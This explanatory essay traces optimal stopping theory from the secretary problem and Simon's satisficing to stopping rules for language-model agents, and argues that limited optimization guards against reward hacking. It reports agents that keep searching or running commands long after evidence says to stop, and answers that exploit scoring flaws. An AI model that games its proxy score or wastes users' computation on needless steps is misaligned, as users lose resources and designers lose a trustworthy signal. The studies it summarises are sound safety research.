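# Optimal stopping and search costs as models of bounded AI agents

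## When to stop searching, and Simon's idea of settling for good enough

Optimal stopping theory is the branch of probability that studies when a searcher should stop looking and act. The searcher sees options or pieces of evidence one at a time, and at some point another look is no longer worth the effort. The problem arises when people sell a house, hire an employee or test a drug. A stopping rule determines, after each observation, whether the searcher continues or stops. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces the field to Abraham Wald's work on statistical tests in the 1940s, although the English mathematician Arthur Cayley had already solved a problem of this kind, about buying lottery tickets, in 1875.

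An AI agent can almost always search further by generating one more candidate answer or checking one more plan, but each extra step uses computation. Some researchers now base stopping rules for language models on optimal stopping theory, and others hope that an agent that searches less hard, such as a quantilizer, would also be safer. An older dispute lies behind both projects. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that real decision makers seldom compute the best moment to stop. Instead, they take the first option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. Many economists reply that an optimal searcher does the same when searching takes time, money or effort. How far they are right depends on what the optimal rules require of the searcher.

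### The secretary problem

An employer interviews ten applicants in random order. After each interview, the employer must immediately hire the applicant or reject them permanently, knowing only how they rank against those already seen. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best of the ten. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, traces the puzzle to Martin Gardner's column in the February 1960 issue of *Scientific American*.

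The best policy is to reject the first few applicants whatever they are like, using them only to set a standard, and then hire the first one who beats everybody seen so far. If the employer skips too few, the standard is low enough for a mediocre applicant to pass, but if they skip too many, they have probably rejected the best applicant.

The chance of success is easy to work out. Suppose the employer skips k applicants out of n, and the best one sits in position i, somewhere after the skipped group. The employer reaches that person only if nobody in between triggered a hire, which happens when the best of the first i − 1 applicants was among the first k. That has probability k/(i − 1). Averaging over all the positions gives

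(k/n) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

With ten applicants, skipping the first three gives a 39.9% chance of hiring the best. Skipping four gives 39.8%, skipping two gives 36.6%, and hiring the first applicant gives 10%. As the number of applicants grows, the best share to skip and the chance of success both approach 1/e, or about 37%, which is why the strategy is popularly called the 37% rule. The chance of success is almost the same with a hundred million applicants as with a hundred.

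The rule is less useful than its fame suggests. The employer has to know in advance how many applicants there are, and the goal of maximizing the chance of hiring the very best one is odd. Three times in ten, the best of the ten applicants is among the three skipped, and the employer then rejects everyone until the last, who gets the job by default. An employer who cares how good the hire is, and not only about getting the very best, should start hiring sooner. If applicants' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the employer should start at around the square root of the number of applicants, so at about the tenth out of a hundred instead of the 38th. The puzzle also assumes that interviews are free, so the employer's only reason to stop early is that rejected applicants do not come back.

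### Wald's test: when is there enough evidence?

After each observation, a statistician collecting evidence faces the same choice as someone searching through candidates. The traditional method fixes the sample size beforehand. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) set out the alternative, a sequential test, in which the statistician checks after each observation whether there is already enough evidence to stop.

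Suppose a tester wants to know whether a machine succeeds on 70% of trials or on 50%, and will tolerate a 5% chance of error in either direction. The tester keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. Each result adds the logarithm of its probability under the 70% hypothesis divided by its probability under the 50% hypothesis. A success therefore adds ln(0.7/0.5), about 0.34, and a failure adds ln(0.3/0.5), about −0.51. The tester stops and accepts 70% if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, or accepts 50% if it falls to −2.94. Nine successes or six failures in a row from the start are enough to end the test.

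If the true rate is 70%, each trial raises the total by an average of 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about 0.082. The test ends at the upper boundary 95% of the time and at the lower one 5% of the time, so the average final total is about 0.9 × 2.94, or 2.65. The test therefore takes an average of roughly 2.65 / 0.082, or 32, trials. If the true rate is 50%, it takes about 30. Both figures ignore the small overshoot past the boundary. A fixed sample with the same error rates needs about 62 trials.

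Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error probabilities as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. The theorem doesn't cover other cases, such as a machine whose real success rate is 60%. Successes and failures then nearly cancel, so the total moves back and forth and the test takes about 50 trials on average, with some runs needing far more trials than the fixed sample.

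*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook, derives the same test from two costs, a fixed one for each observation and a penalty for accepting the wrong hypothesis. The policy with the lowest expected cost is to continue while the probability of one hypothesis, updated on the results so far, stays between two limits, and to stop once it leaves them. Choosing the conventional 5% error rates therefore amounts to judging how much a mistake costs relative to one more trial. The limits usually have to be approximated or computed numerically.

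### When each look has a price

The search cost becomes explicit in the third problem. The searcher draws options one at a time from a known distribution, pays c for each draw, and may go back to any option already seen. Suppose the best one in hand is worth z. A new draw X improves on it by X − z if X is higher, and by nothing otherwise, so the expected gain from one more look is E[max(0, X − z)]. This gain shrinks as z rises, because there is less room left for improvement. At exactly one value of z it equals the cost:

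E[max(0, X − z)] = c.

That z is the reservation value. The searcher should keep drawing until the best option in hand is worth at least z. Considering only one more draw is enough because the best option in hand can never get worse, so if another draw isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later either.

For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to c gives z = 1 − √(2c), for any cost up to one half. Each draw has a 1 − z chance of reaching the threshold, so the search takes 1/√(2c) draws on average. At a cost of 0.02, the reservation value is 0.8 and the searcher makes five draws on average. The accepted option is worth 0.9 on average and the draws cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8. This matches the reservation value because the reservation value is also the expected value of the whole search before it begins.

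If the search cost falls a hundredfold, to 0.0002, the reservation value rises to 0.98 and the average search lengthens to 50 draws. An optimal searcher thus gets choosier as the search cost falls, and as the cost approaches zero it turns into a maximizer, an agent that picks the option with the highest score it can find. Search costs therefore can't be relied on to keep an agent modest if those costs might fall.

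Being able to return to an earlier option doesn't help the searcher here. Draws are unlimited and all come from one distribution, so the threshold never changes, and a searcher who passed over an option once would pass over it again.

Real options are seldom so alike. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) modeled options as closed boxes, each with its own opening fee, delay and distribution of prizes. The searcher may open any number of boxes but keeps only one prize. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, using the equation above with an adjustment for delay. He proved that the best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best prize found so far beats the reservation value of every box still closed.

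This can produce a surprising order. In Weitzman's example, a company can spend 15 on a technology that will save it either 100 or 55, with equal chances, or spend 20 on one that has a one in five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The first takes one period to develop and the second takes two, at 10% interest per period. On its own, the safe project is worth 55.5 and the risky one 19.7. Yet the company should start with the risky project, which has a reservation value of about 58, against about 56 for the safe one. Starting with the risky project gives an expected value of 56.3, while starting with the safe one gives 55.9. If the risky project pays off, the search is over, and if it fails, the company can still develop the safe one. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) gives a version of the example in which a searcher who opens the safe box first should open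 the risky box next whatever the safe one held, so the first result doesn't affect the searcher's next step.

Weitzman warned that the rule does not readily generalize beyond its assumptions. It does not cover cases where the boxes' contents are related, the searcher learns about the distributions while searching, or several boxes can be opened at once.

### Simon's house seller

Simon also worked out an optimal stopping problem, about selling a house, in the appendix to his 1955 paper. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price, takes the highest offer if it exceeds that price, and otherwise waits for the next day. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to receive by waiting, assuming the seller also chooses the best acceptance price on each later day.

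If the house is certain to sell by a known last day, the seller can compute every acceptance price by working backward. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On the last day the seller accepts any offer, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the acceptance price the day before is 0.5. On that day, the seller has a half chance of getting an acceptable offer, averaging 0.75, and otherwise waits for the last offer, worth 0.5 on average. The two days together are therefore worth 0.625, which is the acceptance price one day earlier. The next two prices, working backward, are 0.695 and 0.742, so the acceptance price falls as the deadline approaches. The lecture notes *Optimal Stopping* call this the Cayley-Moser problem and also apply it to job hunting.

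The appendix includes no fee for another day on the market, so the seller loses by waiting only if offers are likely to fall or if the seller discounts later money. Otherwise, only the deadline limits the search, and a seller with unlimited time would hold out for a price ever closer to the maximum.

Simon was interested in how much the seller has to know. Once the acceptance price is set, the seller only has to compare each offer with it, but setting it correctly requires nearly complete information about the distribution of offers on every later day. Simon's own seller lacks this information and uses "a more bumbling kind of rationality". This seller assumes there is some price at which the house is sure to sell eventually, starts with a high acceptance price, and moves it up or down in response to the offers until one meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

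The body of the paper turns this into a general account of choice. A decision maker sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory alternative. Simon called the threshold between the two the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychologists. He anticipated the objection that a seller who calls $15,000 acceptable would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at once, and so has to decide on the $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 is coming.

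Settling for a good enough option can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a line that led to a clearly won position rather than the best line, he could limit the number he examined to fewer than 100 in each of two positions he tried.

Simon offered what he called a vague principle, that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A searcher whose standard falls after failure will eventually find something that meets it. Alternatively, the searcher can keep its standard and widen the range of options, which Simon described as persistence. The standard of a satisficer that adjusts this way need not stay low, since it keeps rising in an easy environment.

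### Stigler's reading and Simon's reply

Six years later, the economist George Stigler brought search into standard economics with *The Economics of Information* (1961), which starts from the fact that sellers ask different prices for the same thing. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. Buyers save by visiting more sellers, but each visit saves less on average than the one before. If half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, a buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average, a buyer who visits two pays $2.25, and a buyer who visits three pays $2.125. The buyer should continue until the expected saving from another visit no longer covers its cost. Years later, in The Christian Science Monitor's *A Stigler forte*, he gave the example of a car buyer who has already seen five dealers and would save perhaps $5 or $10 by visiting fifteen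 more.

On this reading, a searcher who stops early is still a maximizer, because the cost of searching counts too. But Stigler's buyer is not a very good maximizer. Lippman (2016), in *Search and the development of the economics of information*, notes that the model is a fixed-sample search, in which the buyer sets the number of visits in advance. As in Wald's sequential testing, the buyer would do better to decide after each visit whether to continue. Suppose prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each visit costs 0.02. The best fixed plan is six visits, which costs about 0.26 on average, including search. A buyer who stops at the first price of 0.2 or less spends an average of 0.20, also including search.

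Simon replied in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), complaining that Stigler had poured search theory "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He did not dispute the mathematics, and pointed out that he had shown the same formal equivalence himself with the house sale. He also allowed that, in the long run, an aspiration level that adapts to experience might lead to the same choices as optimal search with costs included.

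Simon objected that searchers seldom know the cost of another look or its return, so they must estimate both in a situation that was already too complicated to optimize. Adding search costs to the theory makes the calculation longer, because the decision maker must also work out how much a more accurate calculation is worth. A searcher can instead use an aspiration level, which requires very little information and a reasonable amount of arithmetic.

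Stigler had already conceded part of this. He wrote that a buyer entering a wholly new market has no idea how widely prices vary, and so no idea how much searching is rational. He left that problem to others and thought that buyers usually have a rough notion of the spread. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often people lack this knowledge. Stigler's account seems about right for someone buying a tenth used car, but it is hard to say what the distribution would be for someone choosing a chess move or a company's strategy.

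Economists have often overlooked this difference. In *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, Callebaut (2007) repeats a "hallway syllogism" they use to dismiss Simon: bounded rationality is only satisficing, satisficing is only search theory with computing costs added, so bounded rationality is a minor tweak to optimal search. Callebaut rejects it, and the second step is the weak one. An optimal rule and an aspiration level can both take the form "stop at the first option above a threshold", but they set the threshold in different ways and may adjust it differently when conditions change.

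In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin studied how people decide when to stop searching. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written out in words as a string of additions and subtractions, so finding an option's value took effort. In the ordinary version of the task, they missed the best option almost 38% of the time. In another version, with 76 subjects, the computer picked a random moment, unknown to the student beforehand, and paid out the option selected at that moment. Most students worked through the options one by one and stopped at the first above some fixed level, as Simon described.

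In the second version, later choices were less and less likely to count, so an optimal searcher would have lowered the threshold over time. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this, and suggested that the students were using a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many settings. The students' thresholds did respond to the task, rising when there were more options and when the sums were harder. The rise with harder sums is difficult to reconcile with the reservation-value formula, because harder sums take more effort to evaluate, and a higher search cost should have made the students settle for less.

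## Whether AI agents can weigh the cost of further search

Simon objected to optimal search because searchers seldom know the cost or benefit of searching further. AI systems should be better placed to estimate both than someone selling a house, because their designers can measure the cost of each step and keep records of thousands of earlier searches. So far, the results depend heavily on whether the language model itself decides when to stop. Programs that apply a stopping rule from outside the model can save a lot of computation with little loss of quality, but agents that decide for themselves often keep searching long after they have reason to stop, even when told the cost.

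### The cheapest way to find something good enough

Simon helped show that satisficing has an optimal version. In *Optimal Problem-Solving Search* (1975), he and Joseph Kadane studied the best order in which to search when any acceptable solution will do. In *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, Geiger and Barnett retell Simon and Kadane's example of a hunt for buried treasure. The digger knows what each site costs to dig and how likely it is to hold a chest, and stops at the first chest.

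If the digger can search the sites in any order, going in descending order of success probability divided by cost gives the lowest average cost. Suppose site A costs 10 to dig and has a 0.5 chance of holding treasure, while site B costs 2 and has a 0.2 chance. Starting with B costs 10 on average, since the digger spends 2 on B and another 10 on A in the 80% of cases where B is empty. Starting with A costs 11 on average, since the digger spends 10 on A and another 2 on B half the time. The digger should start with B, although A is more than twice as likely to hold treasure, because the chance of success per unit of cost is 0.1 for B and 0.05 for A.

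The simple order fails when the digger can reach a deep layer only through the ones above it. In an example from Geiger and Barnett, the top layer of one site costs 10 and has a 10% chance of treasure, the worst ratio of all eight layers. But 80% of the time it leads to a layer that costs 1 and has an 80% chance. Together the two layers cost 10.8 on average and succeed 74% of the time, so the digger should start with that top layer despite its poor ratio.

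This theory partly supports the economists' reading of Simon, because the digger minimizes cost by settling for the first acceptable find. But the digger must know every probability and cost in advance, and the theory does not explain where the standard for an acceptable find comes from.

The same ratio matters when designers choose tools for a language-model agent. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how many tools, such as search engines and databases, an agent should receive before it starts a task. Existing software ranks tools by relevance, but relevance alone can lead to the wrong selection when tools differ in cost. Suppose A and B are now tools that add 0.5 and 0.2 to the value of a task, and their costs, at 0.08 of that value per unit, come to 0.8 and 0.16. Only B is worth having, but A ranks higher on relevance, so any cutoff that admits B also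 admits A. Feng and colleagues trained a stopping rule on both scores and costs. In a test on retail tasks, it gave the agent an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, with comparable success.

### When is more thinking worthwhile?

An agent can also search by thinking, for instance by working out the consequences of one more plan. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general rule for this in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They defined the value of a computation as

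E[value of the action chosen after thinking] − value of the action chosen now − cost of thinking,

and the agent should think further only if this is positive. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of the book, lists two kinds of thinking that fail the test: thinking that costs more time than it gains, and thinking that cannot change what the agent does.

Suppose an agent has a plan worth 10 and an alternative that is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, and it can find out which by thinking. Half the time it would switch and gain 4, and otherwise it would keep its plan. The expected gain is therefore 2, and the agent should think if thinking costs less than 2. If the alternative could be worth at most 9, thinking about it would be worth nothing, however uncertain its value. The reservation value is based on the same calculation, but for making another draw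 instead of thinking.

One objection is that estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. The agent would have to decide whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that decision is worth making, and so on. Simon raised much the same objection to adding search costs to economic theory.

The usual reply is to cut the regress short with an approximation that takes little computation. An agent might consider only one more step of thought and assume that it will act immediately afterwards. This is optimal when the agent draws from a known distribution at a fixed search cost, but it can fail in other settings. If changing a decision takes two pieces of evidence, neither has value alone, so an agent that looks one step ahead stops too soon. Still, some reasoning about when to stop can help. Eric Horvitz, in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, built a system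 called Protos that monitored its own progress on a problem to decide when to halt and act. He found that using part of a reasoning budget to choose how to reason could be worthwhile.

The reply seems good enough in practice, but it means accepting part of Simon's argument. An approximation that nobody has shown to be worth the computation it requires is a rule of thumb, and how well it works depends on the environment.

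### Stopping rules applied from outside

The simplest way to search with a language model is best-of-n sampling. A program samples n candidate answers from the model, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, so it is only a proxy for what the designers want. Because n is fixed beforehand, as it was for Stigler's car buyer, an easy question gets as many attempts as a hard one.

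*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as one of Weitzman's boxes. The distribution of scores is unknown, so the paper's program estimates it while sampling. After a minimum number of answers, the program fits a curve to the scores above the median and calculates an optimistic estimate of the reservation value. It stops once the best score so far is higher than this estimate. Because the estimate is optimistic, the program is more likely to sample too much than too little when it has little data.

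Scores also vary so much between prompts that a fixed threshold would make little sense. The program therefore compares each answer's score with an estimate of the 99th percentile of the model's scores on the same prompt. An answer at that level counts as 1, and a weaker one counts as less, depending on how often a rater would probably prefer it to an answer at that level.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, drawing 960 answers for each combination. When they set a cost per answer, the method came close to or beat sampling the best fixed number of answers, without knowing that number in advance. When it drew the same average number of answers as ordinary best-of-n sampling, it found the better answer in more than 54% of comparisons at most of the costs tested.

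Their best-known result, that the program needs 15–35% fewer answers for the same quality, comes from a different version. In that version, the user names a target, such as 0.9 of the benchmark, instead of a price. Kalayci and colleagues recommend it when people know what is good enough but can't say what a further improvement is worth. The target is very close to an aspiration level. It also adapts as Simon suggested, because the benchmark is higher on prompts where the model easily produces high-scoring answers. Simon's house seller also learned from offers, but without calculating probabilities, whereas this program assumes a shape for the distribution of scores and fits it.

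*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a cost for each further answer. Its program starts with three answers, updates its estimates of the average score and the spread after each new one, and stops when the expected gain falls below the cost. If the scores are all similar, it stops early, because another answer is unlikely to be much better. On math problems with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, it used 6.5 answers on average and got 54.0% right, against 55.2% for best-of-n sampling with 32 answers. The comparison with 32 favors *BEACON*, because a smaller fixed number would also have saved computation. Kalayci and colleagues used a stricter comparison, with the fixed number that gives the same quality.

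For questions with a definite answer, a program can do without a reward model by asking a language model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, worked out when to stop asking. Their program learns from earlier questions how scattered the model's answers tend to be, and stops once the leading answer is probably the one the model would give most often. With only two possible answers, this is a version of Wald's test. If the model gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, a lead of four is enough for 95% confidence. With more answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow. Huang and colleagues proved that, when the program knows how the model's answers are distributed, it loses almost nothing at high confidence levels by counting only the top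 two answers separately and lumping the rest together.

The rule was tested on simulated sequences drawn from recorded answers. On a set of commonsense questions, at 99% confidence, GPT-4o mini needed 5.13 answers on average, compared with 7.56 under an earlier rule that used no past data. Accuracy was 85.8% with the new rule and 86.0% with the earlier one. At 95% confidence, the program stopped after a single answer, since the first answer was the model's most common one about 97% of the time. But the confidence applies only to whether an answer is the model's most common one. Across the three models tested, that answer was correct only 87.6% of the time, and more sampling can't fix errors that a model makes consistently.

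### What agents do with the right numbers

In these experiments, the language model only produces answers, and a separate program decides when to stop. An agent that makes this decision itself has to estimate how likely it is to succeed and act on that estimate. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested what happens when the agent is given the probabilities.

In their toy problem, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can check a box or commit to one, and each check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.8, the agent should commit if it is more than 80% sure of a box, and otherwise check the most likely one. A small model, Qwen3-8B, was tested with its reasoning mode on, which lets it work through a problem in writing before answering. It followed the optimal policy in 23% of cases without being told each box's probability of holding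 the prize, and in 94% when it was told. With reasoning mode off, it did so in only 20% of cases even with the probabilities. Providing the probabilities was bound to help, because nobody can reliably follow the optimal policy without them, but the experiment does show that a small model can do the arithmetic.

On more realistic tasks the gains were small. In one, the agent had to decide whether to answer a factual question from memory or look it up and take a penalty. The model's stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average, so Ding and colleagues corrected it using earlier questions and gave the agent the corrected figure. Its average reward, after penalties for lookups, rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In the other task, the agent had to open a data file of unknown format, either testing the format first or just running its code. Giving the agent estimates of the format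 based on the file's name raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240. Among agents that were also trained on the task with reinforcement learning, the reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

The agents' behavior changed more than their rewards did. Trained agents without the estimates tested before running any code, regardless of the relative costs, while those with the estimates adjusted to those costs. This fits Simon's diagnosis quite well, since the agents' main difficulty was getting usable probabilities.

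### Agents left to decide for themselves

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, published later in 2026, Zhang, Wan and colleagues found a problem that better information did not solve. They gave agents questions that required two facts, a search tool and a budget of eight actions. In some runs they replaced the search results with irrelevant paragraphs, either for the whole run or temporarily, so that giving up at once and never giving up were both bad policies. They also asked the agents whether each result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation.

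Where Zhang and colleagues recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

The original instructions left out the budget and the fact that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing might have been reasonable. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried adding this information. The table shows the average success of four models over six conditions, ranging from a tool that always works to one that never does.

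| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Stopping rule stated in words | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Budget stated | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Budget and price per search stated | 32.6% | 31.7% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Stopping rule enforced | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |

In the last condition, the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) blocked every action except answering after five useless results in a row. Telling the models this rule without enforcing it did little. Telling them the budget helped some models as much as enforcement did, and helped Qwen2.5-7B more, but the three smaller models mostly answered only when the budget was about to run out. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to sixteen actions, these models roughly doubled their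 searches on a failing tool and gained nothing. Deducting 0.05 points per search, with 1 point for a correct answer, didn't change this. By contrast, once Claude Haiku 4.5 knew about the deduction, it answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues compared agents at the same step with different histories to see what they were responding to. An agent that weighs the evidence should be more likely to give up on the tool after an unbroken run of useless results than after a run that included a useful one. Under the original instructions, the four models in the table were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to give up after the unbroken run. That is partly sensible, because an agent with one useful result has something to base an answer on. With the rule enforced, they were 33 to 37 points more likely to give up after the unbroken run, but a difference in this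 direction was guaranteed because the harness was making the decision.

Enforcing the rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved only from 63.2% to 65.3%, which was not statistically significant on 100 questions. Sonnet 5 was also the only agent whose unprompted stopping partly followed the evidence, so the problem may shrink as models improve. However, more reasoning doesn't reliably fix it. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing tool, but it also gave up too early on many where the tool would have recovered. Zhang and colleagues chose the limit of five for tools that recover after at most three failures, and the rule can make an agent quit just before a slower tool recovers.

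### When is a program finished?

Coding agents face a harder version of the decision, because their evidence of success can be wrong. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 runs in which agents built on eight open models tried to fix real software bugs. After each command, the researchers checked the agent's code changes so far against tests the agent never saw.

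After its own tests first passed, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in a simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and 66% in a more elaborate one, SWE-agent. In 80–87% of those mini-SWE-agent runs, the agent ended up submitting the patch it already had when the tests first passed.

Some caution was justified, because the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed. Even when the agent ran its copy of the file that contained the hidden tests, 28% of the patches that passed were wrong, because that copy lacked the tests for the bug. But continuing seldom helped. The agent later repaired a faulty patch in only 2–6% of the runs with a passing test in mini-SWE-agent, and in 7–9% in SWE-agent. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they fixed.

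Yang and colleagues also asked Qwen3.6-27B, at its first passing test, whether to submit. It answered yes in only 6–7% of 439 cases, but the patch was already correct in 61–72% of the cases where it continued. Telling it at the start to submit once the relevant tests passed cut the cost by 8.4%. Letting a fresh copy of the model decide when to stop, given only the bug report, the patch and the test result, cut it by 14.0%.

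A simple external rule did better by submitting the patch as soon as the same version had passed the agent's tests twice. In 386 new mini-SWE-agent runs, the rule cut cost by 22.8% and the share of bugs fixed by 1.0 percentage point, though the data were too noisy to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. In SWE-agent, where the agent's later work repaired more patches, the rule cut cost by 54% and the share of bugs fixed by 2.8 points.

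The best number of passes to wait for depends on how much the user values a fixed bug. For SWE-agent, stopping at the first pass was best if a fix was worth no more than the price of about 300,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge for models. If a fix was worth the price of ten million tokens, it was best to wait for the fourth or fifth pass. An agent would need the fix's value to stop optimally, but SWE-agent had no way to obtain it.

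Agents can learn to stop without an external rule. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on its own earlier runs, cut off where the rule would have ended them. On new tasks, without the rule, the agent saved 30% of the cost on average, and its bug-fix rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. When the training runs were cut off at random points, the agent gave up almost at once and fixed only 2.2% of the bugs. But the agent trained on the rule's stopping points was copying a rule that somebody else had chosen, including its weaknesses. In SWE-agent it saved 57% of the cost and its fix rate fell by 3.2 points, just as the rule would have done on the same tasks.

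## The case that limited search is safer than maximizing

The stopping rules described so far end a search when the chance of a higher score no longer justifies the money or computation needed for another look. They are based on the assumption that a higher score is better. But an AI agent usually searches for a high proxy score, which only approximates what its designers want. Supporters of limited optimization, meaning any design that deliberately restricts how hard an agent searches for high scores, argue that an agent with a proxy score should stop early even when searching further would take no money or computation.

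### Why the winning option is overrated

Suppose a program scores a hundred candidate answers and keeps the best. Each score is the answer's true value plus some error. The winner probably scored highest partly because it is a good answer and partly because its error was favorable, so its score is probably too high, even if the errors average zero over all hundred answers. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

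The curse alone does not make longer search harmful, because the true value of the chosen answer can rise along with the exaggeration in its score. If true values and errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of ten answers has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. With a hundred answers, those averages rise to 3.5 and 1.8.

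Longer search eventually lowers the true value of the chosen answer when the highest scores come from something other than quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Suppose honest answers are worth anything from 0 to 1, with equal probability, and are scored accurately. One answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it scores higher than every honest answer but is worth nothing. Keeping the best of 10 answers then gives an average true value of 0.90, and keeping the best of 31 gives 0.94. Keeping the best of 1,000 gives only 0.37, even though the average score is higher, because a sample that large will probably include an exploit.

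### Finding the point where search starts to hurt

Khalaf and colleagues call this turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, more selection lowers the average true value although the proxy score keeps rising. According to their theorem, as selection increases, the average true value either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once, provided three conditions hold. The true value must stay within fixed limits, more selection must shift probability consistently toward higher-scoring answers, and the proportional change in an answer's probability must rise smoothly with its score. Best-of-n sampling meets the last two conditions.

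The theorem allows for steady improvement, although its title calls reward hacking inevitable. The decline comes if true value rises with the score among the worst answers and falls with it among the best. The theorem also requires true value to change direction at most once as the score rises, a condition the paper leaves out. Suppose an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all answers has a true value of 0.4 + u − 2u¹⁰ + 3u¹⁰⁰. The average result of best-of-n sampling then climbs to 0.79 at two answers, falls to 0.52 at nineteen and recovers to 1.07 at a hundred, so a designer who stopped at the first peak would miss a much better result.

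A single peak is fairly easy to find. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which further selection neither raises nor lowers the average true value. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n sampling, which picks randomly among the n answers but favors those with higher proxy scores.

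One test used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, with the proxy score reversed at the top of the range so that the best summaries looked worst. Even when this affected only the top 5%, the tuned softer method did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n sampling once n reached about 50. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on the preferences of a larger one, which stood in for the true value, to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where true value rose and then fell as n increased, tuning n kept the program at the peak. With some of the small models, any selection made the answers worse.

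In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues had already used a stopping rule against the same problem in agents that learn by trial and error. They trained agents on imperfect proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge. In 19.3% of about 30,000 runs, the true reward rose and then fell as the agents optimized the proxy harder.

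They explain this geometrically. Every possible way of behaving is a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. As long as the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving toward the proxy at first raises both rewards. Once the agent reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one.

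The rule that Karwowski and colleagues derived resembles a reservation value, since the agent stops when further gains become too small. But the cutoff depends on how much the designer distrusts the proxy. If the designer believes the two directions are at most θ degrees apart, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. When θ is 30 degrees, the cutoff is half the highest rate.

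The rule prevented the decline in every test. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could begin to fall. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the designer sets θ too low, the rule may not help.

Both methods therefore need some knowledge of the true value, either a sample of it or a bound on how far the proxy strays from it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can tell in advance at what point the proxy will fail, so developers should limit optimization on principle. This argument seems too strong for tasks where experts can judge a sample of results. It is more convincing for an agent that makes plans no one has seen before, which needs a limit on optimization that works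 even if nobody knows where that point is.

### Quantilizers

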